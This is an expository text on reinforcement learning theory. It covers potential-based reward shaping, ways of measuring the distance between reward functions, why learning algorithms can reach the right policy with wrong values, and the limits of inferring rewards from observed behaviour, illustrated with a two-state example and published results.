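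Grześ's rule gives a harmless version. With γ = 0.5, the potential is −2 before the end and 0 at the end, so the last step earns 0.5 × 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 1. The agent would have collected the same total, 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, by continuing forever, so it loses nothing by finishing early.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines rewards written by language models and warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed finish. A one-off bonus for reaching a milestone avoids the repetition but can still change which runs the agent prefers.

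Some tasks give a reward only at the end. If actions have deterministic outcomes and discounting does not favour short runs over long ones, replacing that reward with another that ranks the outcomes in the same order does not change the best policy, because the same outcome still has the highest reward.

The argument fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose that a player who is narrowly ahead can play safe and win by 1 point for certain, or attack and win by 30 points with probability 0.6 but lose by 5 with probability 0.4. An agent that maximises the expected margin attacks, because attacking gives 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 5 = 16 points on average. An agent that maximises the chance of winning plays safe, because that raises the chance from 0.6 to 1. The two agents choose differently even though a larger margin never turns a win into a loss. When outcomes depend on chance, the changes to a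 final payoff that preserve the best policy in general are multiplying it by a positive number and adding the same constant to every outcome.

### Shaping on a running robot and in language agents

Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), tested whether the theory matters in a large problem by training a simulated humanoid robot to run using ten leg joints. All the agents received basic rewards for matching a commanded speed and for moving smoothly and efficiently. One group received nothing else. A second also received direct bonuses at every step for an upright body, a height near 0.6 metres and well-placed leg joints. A third received the same three bonuses as potentials, so it earned them only for improvements.

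Ten training runs of each kind all reached similar performance. The potential version ended slightly higher and learned slightly faster, though Jeon and colleagues call the gain in learning speed marginal. Its results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, against 1.905 with direct bonuses and 2.025 with the basic rewards alone. It was also far less sensitive to the weight of each bonus, which they varied from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Large direct bonuses led the robot to hold its body upright at the expense of running. Average body height shows the same effect on a smaller scale, at 0.596 metres with direct bonuses and 0.639 with potentials.

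The learning algorithm discounted by 0.99, but they set γ to 1 in the shaping term because training was more stable that way. The exact formula, which uses γ = 0.99, penalizes the robot for holding a good posture, since a potential that stays at 1 yields 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at each step. Their version equals the exact one plus a direct reward of 0.01 Φ(s′). This extra reward breaks strict invariance and could distort the policy, but it is a hundredth of the size of an ordinary direct bonus.

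Several systems from 2026 use potentials, and they differ in how much of the guarantee they keep:

- *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its potential from a model that reads images and text. It sets the potential to zero in terminal states. It also updates the potential during training, which is safe because potentials that vary over time cancel along a run in the same way.
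- *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) rewards progress in web navigation and accepts a weaker guarantee, on the grounds that true potentials are unknown in such large problems.
- *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of attempts by language-model agents at tasks that take many turns. It uses the difference in potential from one step to the next to judge which steps deserve the credit.

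Keeping the best policy is useful only if the original reward was right. *medR* (2026) makes this point about learning medical treatment from records where the basic reward is whether the patient survives. Survival alone does not describe ideal care, so *medR* improves the reward with potentials based on the patient's health and does not aim to keep the best policy unchanged.

### Measuring the difference between two rewards

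Comparing a learned reward with the true reward number by number can give a misleading idea of how much they differ. The three reward columns in the table above look unrelated, yet they rank all policies identically. A tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

Gleave and colleagues designed a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes shaping before it compares anything. It replaces each reward R with a standard form

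C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn at random. Raising the potential of the current state s lowers R(s, a, s′) but raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. The potential of the next state cancels in a similar way, and the last term removes any constant. In the two-state world, with uniform random draws, the standard form is −0.125 for staying in A, 0.125 for moving from A, 0.625 for staying in B and −0.625 for moving from B. All three reward columns in the table give these same four numbers.

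EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores scale, so the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones. The reward function that gives −4 for staying in A has an EPIC distance of about 0.47 from the original.

A small distance limits the regret, which is the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. The limit holds even in environments with different dynamics, provided that the chosen transitions cover those the agents will meet. Gleave and colleagues checked this in a maze where a point must get round a wall to a goal, using four learned rewards:

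| Reward learned from | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return in the training maze | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward itself | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons between runs | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, reward depends on state only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, reward depends on state and action | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

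They also designed a reward to make EPIC fail. It matched the true reward except for a large bonus at a spot that agents rarely visit. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.02 when the transitions came from random behaviour and almost 0 when they came from an expert. The distance rose to 0.40 only with a mixture of the two, which reached the spot. An agent trained on this reward got a return of −30.4.

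EPIC's random draws also include transitions that cannot happen, such as jumps across a room. *Calculus on MDPs* notes that this can make EPIC's distances between rewards unreasonably large. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that a learned reward is inaccurate on transitions unlike those in its training data. Its alternative, DARD, uses the environment's dynamics to choose the transitions.

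Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, go further and tie the measure to one environment. Their standard form also ignores how a reward is spread over the possible next states, as long as the average for each action is the same. One way to compute it is to take any fixed policy π and use

c(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γVπ(S′) ] − Vπ(s)

where Vπ is the value function of π under R. This is the advantage function of π. For the coin-flipping policy in the two-state world it gives −0.125, 0.125, 0.625 and −0.625, the same numbers as EPIC, because flipping a coin there leads to either state with equal probability. STARC then divides by the overall size of the standard form and measures the distance between the results.

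The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for that regret to be low. EPIC cannot give a lower bound, and Gleave and colleagues explain why no measure that ignores the dynamics can. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy does equally well, so regret is always zero however different the rewards are.

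To test the measures, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. STARC's correlation with regret was 0.856, against 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Changing the distance formula raised STARC's correlation to 0.873 in one variant and cut EPIC's to 0.052 in another.

They also tested STARC on a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, estimating the distance from samples. A shaped copy of the true reward should have been at distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90, probably because random errors add up instead of cancelling. The ranking was still correct, with estimates of 1.26 for a reward with a second, smaller target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward.

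## Learning algorithms with the right policy and the wrong values

Potential-based shaping deliberately changes the values without changing the best action. Learning algorithms often reach the right policy with the wrong values even without shaping, because their estimates can rank the actions correctly while still being far from V*. In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the estimates, they may stay inaccurate throughout training.

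### The policy settles first

Value iteration computes V* by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. Each pass over all the states is called a sweep. The table shows value iteration on the two-state world, starting from zero. The last four columns give each action's reward plus half the current V of the next state, which a greedy agent compares to choose an action.

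| Sweeps | V(A) | V(B) | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 1.875 | 0.375 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

After one sweep, V is (0, 1) instead of the true (1, 2), but the greedy policy is already optimal. Both values are too low by 1, and each later sweep halves that error without changing how the actions rank. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true values would be 99 and 100. One sweep would still give (0, 1) and the optimal policy, but it would take 459 sweeps to bring the values within 1 of the true ones.

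*Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* explains why this happens. Adding the same number to every entry of Q* doesn't change which action is best in any state, so the greedy policy is optimal for every table of the form "Q* plus a constant". These tables form a line, and the greedy policy is also optimal for tables close enough to it. How close depends on the action gap, which is the difference in Q* between a state's best action and the next best. If every entry is within δ of a table on the line, the best action's value can be too low by δ and another action's too high by δ, so the best action still ranks first as long as the gap exceeds 2δ. The smallest gap in the two-state world is 0.5, which allows errors of just under 0.25. Once a table is that close, every further sweep brings it closer to the line, so the policy stays optimal.

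In the long run, the distance to the line shrinks at least as fast as γ per sweep, and often faster. If the optimal policy is unique, the eventual rate is γ times the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix under that policy. The larger that size, the longer the starting state affects where the agent is likely to be. In the two-state world the eigenvalue is 0, because the agent is in B after one step wherever it began. The paper's example has three states, γ = 0.95 and a rate of about 0.53. At those rates, reducing the error a hundredfold takes 8 sweeps for the differences between entries and 90 for the values themselves.

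The faster rate is not guaranteed from every starting table. A guarantee would require every sequence of policies to eventually make different starting points overlap, but the policy "always stay" keeps A and B apart forever. The run from zero happens to avoid this problem.

Small gaps between action values also delay the right policy. If the reward for staying in A were 0.49, moving would still be best, but only by 0.01, and value iteration from zero would give staying as the best action until it had completed five sweeps.

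The span of a list of numbers is the largest minus the smallest. *Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms* (2025) analyses a rule that stops value iteration when the span of the latest change in V is at most ε(1 − γ)/γ, which guarantees a policy within ε of optimal. In the two-state world, the second sweep adds 0.5 to both values, so the span of the change is 0 and the algorithm can stop at V = (0.5, 1.5) with an optimal policy. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) proves that when the optimal policy is unique, the span of suitably normalised values contracts even at γ = 1, where the values themselves can grow without limit.

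### Subtracting the average reward

In a task that never ends, most of a value can be a constant that no decision depends on. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a decomposition that goes back to Blackwell's work of 1962:

V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + D(s) + e(s)

Here r̄ is the policy's long-run average reward per step. D(s), the differential value, is the total by which the agent's rewards exceed or fall short of that average when it starts in s. The error term e(s) goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

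Under the optimal policy of the two-state world, r̄ = 1, so with γ = 0.5 the constant is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Subtracting it from the state values leaves −1 for A and 0 for B, because an agent starting in A misses one reward of 1. With γ = 0.99 the constant grows to 100, but the remainders are still −1 and 0.

Reward centering estimates r̄ separately and subtracts it from every reward, so that the value estimates only have to represent the remainder. Naik and colleagues tested it with Q-learning on a queueing task, in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 depending on how many servers are free. These are the sizes of the highest Q-values in the states the agent visited towards the end of training:

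| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 26.6 | 267.9 | 1,434.5 |
| Q-learning with centering | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Judging by ordinary Q-learning's values at γ = 0.9 and 0.99, the average reward is about 2.7 per step, so the constant at γ = 0.999 should be near 2,700. Ordinary Q-learning had apparently gotten only about halfway there when training stopped. It performed worse as γ approached 1, and the centered version matched or beat it at every discount factor. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward also changed ordinary Q-learning's performance but had little effect on the centered version's.

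The simplest estimate of r̄ is a running average of the observed rewards, but this reflects the policy that gathers the data, which may differ from the policy being evaluated. In a test with seven states, the correct average was 0.25, but the running average settled near 0.5 under one data-gathering policy. An error of k in r̄ leaves a constant of k/(1 − γ) in every value, or 25 here at γ = 0.99. Naik and colleagues therefore also adjust r̄ with the temporal-difference error, the bracketed term in the Q-learning rule.

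Centering does not suit tasks that end. Their long-run average reward is undefined, and subtracting a constant from every reward can change the best policy, as it did on Ng and colleagues' grid.

Later work has applied the method to larger problems. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found average gains from it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) shows that the version based on the prediction error can become unstable in deeper settings, and that computing the error differently reduces the instability.

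### Widening the gap between actions

With the constant gone, only the differences between actions matter, and in long tasks these are small compared with the values. In the two-state world with γ = 0.99, moving from A immediately is worth 99, and staying for one step first is worth 98.01. Underestimating the first value and overestimating the second by just over half a per cent each would reverse their order.

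Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) noticed in *Increasing the Action Gap* that Q* gives a bad action a higher value than the policy of always taking it. With γ back at 0.5, Q*(A, stay) = 0.5 is the value of staying once and then moving, but an agent that always stays in A gets 0. Their "consistent" update therefore assumes that whenever an action leads back to the same state, the agent repeats it.

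They also studied a rule called advantage learning, adapted from earlier work by Leemon Baird, which does not need to recognise a repeated state:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − α [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

V(s) is the highest current Q-value in s, and α is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The last term is zero for the action that currently looks best and lowers all the others. Once the estimates settle, every gap is 1/(1 − α) times its original size:

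| State | Action | Q* | Consistent update | Advantage learning, α = 0.5 | Advantage learning, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| A | move | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | stay | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | move | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −13 |

All four columns have the same best actions and the same V*. The last column would be the true Q* if the reward were −4.5 for staying in A and −13.5 for moving from B. So advantage learning learns the Q-function of a different reward, one of many with the same optimal policy.

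Bellemare and colleagues proved that the highest Q-value in each state converges to V*, and inferior actions stay inferior, if every update obeys two bounds. The new Q(s, a) may not exceed the ordinary Bellman update, and it may not fall below that update by more than α[V(s) − Q(s, a)], with α less than 1. Early in learning, the best action may not have the highest Q-value, so the rule lowers its value, but they showed that this cannot continue forever. If several actions tie for best, the theorem guarantees the correct value for only one of them.

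The conditions allow some strange algorithms, such as a "lazy" rule that updates a Q-value only when the change would affect the greedy choice. This rule can stop at many different Q-tables, all with the correct V* and an optimal policy.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the consistent update on the bicycle simulator that Randløv and Alstrøm had used, storing values on a coarse grid. The ordinary update at first produced policies that circled the goal forever, while the consistent update soon produced policies that reached it. On Atari video games, they changed only the learning rule of DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which runs Q-learning with a neural network. Advantage learning scored significantly higher than the original on 37 of 60 games and lower on one. In a separate comparison under DQN's original training conditions, the median improvement was 8.4% and the mean 27.0%, so a few games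 account for much of the gain.

### Overestimated values

Q-learning updates each estimate using the highest estimate in the next state, which is more likely to be one that errs upwards, so the errors do not average out. Suppose that two actions are equally good and that each estimate has an independent error, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The higher estimate then exceeds the true value by 1/3 on average. With 18 equally good actions, the number of moves on a full Atari controller, the average excess is 0.89.

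A gap between the actions' values reduces the bias. With the same errors and two actions, the average excess falls to 0.14 for a gap of 0.5, as in state A, and to 0.005 for a gap of 1.5, as in state B. It disappears at a gap of 2, because the better action then always has the higher estimate. Bellemare and colleagues suggested that this reduction in bias is one reason advantage learning helps. On a recorded game of Space Invaders, their agents' networks had much wider gaps than DQN's, and lower, more realistic value estimates.

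van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, compared DQN's estimates with the discounted returns its policies actually earned. The estimates were too high in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Pong the excess was slight and DQN still played optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the estimates soared, and the scores dropped as they did so. Raising every value by the same amount would do no harm, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, but the errors differ between states and actions. Q-learning then passes them on to earlier states, so they distort the agent's view of which states are worth reaching.

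The remedy, Double DQN, picks the next action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy, so that a chance error in one is less likely to be repeated in the other. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5 to 114.7 and the score in Asterix rose from 70 to 180. But the score in Centipede fell from 63 to 21.

Follow-ups from 2025 suggest that overestimation is not always harmful. *ADDQ* (2025) argues that the harm comes from local differences in overestimation, and switches between ordinary and double Q-learning according to how uncertain the local estimates are. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) trains two Q-functions instead of using an old copy of one as the second. This method outperforms Double DQN and overestimates less, but the paper also finds that reducing overestimation does not always improve play.

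*Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) applies something like centering within each state. The network produces a small number for each action, and a fixed final layer adds a multiple of their average to all of them. For example, if the outputs are 3 and 1 and the multiple is 2, the layer adds 4 to each, giving Q-values of 7 and 5. Experience with one action therefore shifts the estimates of all the actions in that state, and the network does not have to learn their common part separately for each. Across 57 Atari games, the layer improved overall scores, widened the action gaps and greatly reduced overestimation.

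### Policy churn

Small changes to the value function can alter the policy, even though large errors can leave it intact. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, compared the greedy actions of a Double DQN agent before and after single learning updates on Atari games. One update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states, which amounts to roughly a million changes per state over the ten million updates of a typical run. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

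In small problems with a separate table entry for every action in every state, exact value iteration changes the greedy action about once per state in total. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update based on a few dozen examples shifts the estimates everywhere. Schaul and colleagues attribute churn to the combination of such a network and noisy updates. Churn persisted when they fixed the training data and when they replaced the learning targets with observed returns, but dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function.

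An update changes the greedy action when it raises another action's estimated value, relative to the current greedy action's, by more than the gap between them. Advantage learning, which widens these gaps, reduced churn substantially.

Small gaps also limit how much return an agent loses by choosing suboptimal actions. An agent that always takes an action with gap g loses at most g/(1 − γ). In the variant where staying in A gives a reward of 0.49, the gap is 0.01 and staying forever has value 0.98 instead of 1. Many Atari situations have no gap, for instance when a character is falling and the controls do nothing. This helps to explain how an agent playing Pong about as well as possible could still change its greedy action in about 5% of states at each update.

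Churn can even help, because an agent whose preferred action keeps changing tries more actions. DQN normally explores by taking a small share of its actions at random. When Schaul and colleagues removed these random actions after the opening phase of training, the agent still learned well in many games. In another variant, they kept the random actions but chose the rest with an old copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames. This removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour and sometimes lowered scores. With neither churn nor random actions, performance collapsed in most games.

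Later studies give more weight to the harm. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) found that value churn and policy churn reinforce each other, and that reducing both improved learning across a range of tasks. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) traces a failure of PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a policy alongside a value estimate, in a small maze called Four Rooms. The value estimates were too high in rarely visited parts of the maze, and the policy there got worse. The policy then steered the agent away from those parts, so the agent never gathered the data that would have corrected the estimates. Holding the policy fixed until the value estimates had nearly stopped changing avoided the problem, and the agent found the optimal policy.

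Near-ties also make results hard to reproduce. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran a greedy planner 500 times on a chain of states with tiny action gaps and got 168 different policies. When the planner treated actions within 0.03 of the best as tied, the number fell to 12.

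## Agents that choose better actions more often

A greedy agent makes the same choice whether its best action is better than the next best by 0.01 or by 100. An agent that sometimes takes worse actions, and takes them less often the worse they are, reveals more about its value function, because how often it takes each action depends on the sizes of the gaps in value. Research on inferring rewards from human behavior typically assumes that people choose in this second way, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022).

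### Where the probabilities come from

Entropy measures how random a choice is. If an agent chooses action a with probability m(a), the entropy of its choice is −Σ m(a) log m(a), with natural logarithms. It is zero if one action is certain and highest if all actions are equally likely. A soft-optimal policy maximises the expected discounted sum, over all steps, of the reward plus λ (lambda) times the entropy of the choice, where λ > 0 sets the weight on entropy. The soft value V(s) is the maximum of this expected sum starting from state s, and the soft Q-value is Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

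In each state, the agent therefore picks the probabilities m that maximise

Σ m(a) [Q(s, a) − λ log m(a)]

To solve this, define

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

The definition of V makes the probabilities π(a | s) sum to 1. It also means that Q(s, a) = V(s) + λ log π(a | s). Substituting this into the agent's objective gives

V(s) − λ Σ m(a) log [m(a)/π(a | s)]

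The sum in the last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when m equals π and positive otherwise. The agent does best by choosing π, and its expected total is then V(s).

Taking logarithms of the policy gives the equation on which the rest depends:

λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the soft advantage of the action. An observer who knows λ can calculate it from how often the agent takes the action.

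Under the original rewards of the two-state world and λ = 1, the soft-optimal agent moves from A 59% of the time and stays in B 79% of the time. Its soft values are 1.76 for A and 2.46 for B, higher than the ordinary values of 1 and 2 because they include the bonus for randomness. With λ = 0.1, the agent moves from A 99.3% of the time, and as λ shrinks to zero, the policy becomes greedy.

### One reward for every value function

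Now suppose the observer does not know the rewards but knows that λ = 1, and sees the agent move from A with probability 0.8 and stay in B with probability 0.9. In A, moving is better than staying by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. In B, staying is better than moving by log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

The values of the states remain open. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v on states, exactly one reward makes the policy soft-optimal and v its soft value function:

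r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

This is the formula for the rewards that fit an optimal policy, with Ψ renamed v and the unknown gap g(s, a) replaced by −λ log π(a | s), which the observer knows. Here are the results for two choices of v:

| State | Action | Probability | Reward for v = (0, 0) | Reward for v = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | 3.39 |
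| A | move | 0.8 | −0.22 | 9.78 |
| B | stay | 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| B | move | 0.1 | −2.30 | −7.30 |

To see why the formula works, put this reward into the equation for the soft value. Let g(s) now stand for the difference between the resulting soft value and v(s), divided by λ. The equation becomes

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′))

The right-hand side is an average of terms that all lie between exp(γ min g) and exp(γ max g). Therefore min g ≥ γ min g and max g ≤ γ max g, so min g cannot be negative and max g cannot be positive. Hence g is zero everywhere and the soft value is v. This is the only reward that works, because the policy and v determine r(s, a) through the equation for the soft advantage.

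With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards. The policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state's value.

In the column for v = (0, 0), the future is worth the same to the agent wherever it goes, so the immediate reward alone explains each choice. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly assume this, and so treat the agent as short-sighted.

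Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same characterisation for continuous state spaces and then use a least-squares rule to pick one reward from the set. The rule makes the target of estimation unique, but they state explicitly that it does not remove the ambiguity.

### What remains free

Changing v in the formula amounts to potential-based shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the reward can also depend on the next state, a soft-optimal policy determines it up to potential-based shaping and redistribution among next states. Redistribution is any change to r(s, a, s′) that leaves its average for each state and action the same. If moving from A succeeded half the time, a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure would lead to the same policy as a reward of 0 for both.

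The theorem also covers the Boltzmann-rational agent, which takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/λ), where Q* is the ordinary optimal Q-function. This agent plans as if it would act perfectly from the next step on, whereas the soft-optimal agent takes its own later randomness into account. Under the original rewards with λ = 1, the Boltzmann-rational agent moves from A 62% of the time and stays in B 82% of the time, both slightly more often than the soft-optimal agent.

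Neither kind of freedom changes the ranking of policies, so a soft-optimal policy determines the whole ranking in its own environment. If λ is known, it also determines the differences in return. For example, under both reward columns in the table, an agent that starts in A, moves to B and stays there forever gets a return 2.89 higher than one that stays in A forever.

### The economists' version

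Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. At each step, every action carries a random bonus or cost, called a shock, which the agent sees and the observer does not. The agent takes the action with the highest sum of value and shock, without randomising. If the shocks have a Type I extreme value distribution, the agent's choice frequencies follow the same formula as the soft-optimal policy, with λ as the scale of the shocks.

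Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, proved for a much wider class of shocks that the choice frequencies in a state determine the differences between its actions' values. Most earlier studies re-solved the agent's whole decision problem for every candidate set of preferences. Hotz and Miller first estimated the frequencies from data and then converted them into values, which took far less computing.

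They applied their method to contraception, using data from a 1975 survey of American couples. In a simplified version, a couple decides each period whether to be sterilised, and its utility depends on how many children it has. Suppose that 80% of couples with a given family size and length of marriage choose to remain fertile. With Type I extreme value shocks of scale 1, the value of remaining fertile is log 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than that of sterilisation. Sterilisation ends all further decisions, so its value depends only on the children the couple already has. With that value as a reference, the value of remaining fertile can be calculated from the next period's choice frequencies alone.

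Most problems have no such fixed point. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out what an economist has to assume to get the levels as well as the differences: the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future utility of one reference action in every state. Given these assumptions, only one set of utilities for the other actions fits the data. Under different assumptions, other utilities fit the same data equally well.

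In the two-state world, fixing the reward of one action in each state supplies two equations for the two free values. The answer depends heavily on which action serves as the reference:

| Assumption | V(A) | V(B) | Remaining rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving pays 0 in both states | 1.83 | 3.22 | staying pays −0.69 in A and 1.50 in B |
| Staying pays 0 in both states | 3.22 | 0.21 | moving pays 2.89 from A and −3.70 from B |

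The agent behaves identically in both rows, but state B is worth more in one and state A in the other. Here, setting a reference action's utility to zero determines which state has the higher value, even though it can look like a harmless choice of units.

The discount factor must also come from outside the data. Magnac and Thesmar cite Charles Manski's 1993 proof that any dynamic model of this kind fits the data exactly as well as a static model in which the agent ignores the future. The rewards in the column for v = (0, 0) show why, because they produce the observed policy for any discount factor, including zero.

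### Predictions that do not need the levels

Economists usually want to know people's preferences so they can predict how people will respond to a new policy. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions, whose effect depends on how much investors want to trade.

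Some such questions can be answered even though the levels are unknown. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 each time it moves from A. The penalty changes every reward function that fits the earlier behaviour in the same way, so these functions still differ only by shaping and all lead to the same new policy. The agent will move from A 69% of the time instead of 80%. It will also stay in B 93% of the time instead of 90%, because if it leaves B it now incurs the penalty when it returns. An optimal policy would not have been enough to predict these changes.

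The forecast fails when the dynamics change. Suppose that moving from A starts to fail half the time, while the agent still receives the reward for the attempt. Under the rewards for v = (0, 0), the agent still tries to move 80% of the time, because both states are worth the same to it. Under the rewards for v = (10, 0), it tries 96% of the time, because each attempt gives a reward of 9.78 and a failed attempt leaves it in A, where it can get that reward again. The agent's earlier behaviour is consistent with both sets of rewards, so it doesn't determine which prediction is right.

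If rewards can depend on the next state, even less carries over. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the average reward of an action in the new environment could be anything. In this example, the agent had never failed when it tried to leave A, so its behaviour contained no information about the reward for failing.

Magnac and Thesmar identify another quantity that can be found without knowing the levels of the value function. Given the discount factor and the shock distribution, the data determine how much better it is to take some action and then the reference action than to take the reference action twice, acting optimally afterwards in both cases. If moving is the reference action, an agent in A does 0.35 better by moving twice than by staying and then moving, whatever the values of the states.

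Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, make the general point that a model can give definite predictions even when it leaves preferences undetermined. They extend the analysis to changes in the set of available actions and to changes in payoffs that do more than add a fixed amount. However, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that only a small set of predictions can be determined as a single number, and they study how far the data can narrow down the others.

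Cao and colleagues show that an observer can also remove the freedom by watching the same agent under a second discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment. The observer cannot infer λ from the policy, because doubling λ and all the rewards leaves the policy unchanged. Without λ, the observer can predict neither the toll's effect nor the size of any gap. If λ were 2, the same toll would seem half as large to the agent, and it would move from A 75% of the time instead of 69%. The designer sets the corresponding number for a language model trained with a penalty for leaving a reference model, but nobody sets it for a person.

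### The same behaviour from an opposite goal

The equation for the soft advantage relies on the assumption that the agent takes better actions more often. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case without any such assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy perfectly must still work out which planner and reward function produced it.

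Any reward will fit, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. Three of the ways to split a policy are especially simple:

- a planner that follows this policy whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for the others
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for the others

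Reversing both the planner and the rewards leaves the predicted behavior unchanged, whatever the planner. An agent that moves from A 80% of the time may be trying to collect the rewards in the table above, or it may be trying to collect as little as possible of their negatives. Observing it in more environments does not help, because the reversed pair predicts the same behavior in all of them. This ambiguity is much worse than the freedom to choose v, because changing v never turns the best policy into the worst.

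Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the true planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Reversing both signs barely lengthens the program, so the true pair and its reverse are about equally simple. The three pairs in the list are close to the simplest possible, because a short program can build each of them from the policy.

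Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would recognise as correct is more complex than these, since it must record how strong each human bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this claim as a conjecture with qualitative support, and the problem of the reversed pair does not depend on it. Both arguments require a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest program.

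The result shows that preferences cannot be learned from behaviour with no assumptions about the planner, but weak assumptions may be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann write that there is "no reason for despair", because many possible assumptions are weaker than noisy optimality. People regularly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The soft-optimal model makes one such assumption by requiring λ to be positive, which is enough to exclude the reversed agent.

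### When the choice rule is slightly wrong

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong λ only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. They also prove that no other error in the soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational model is guaranteed to preserve the exact ranking.

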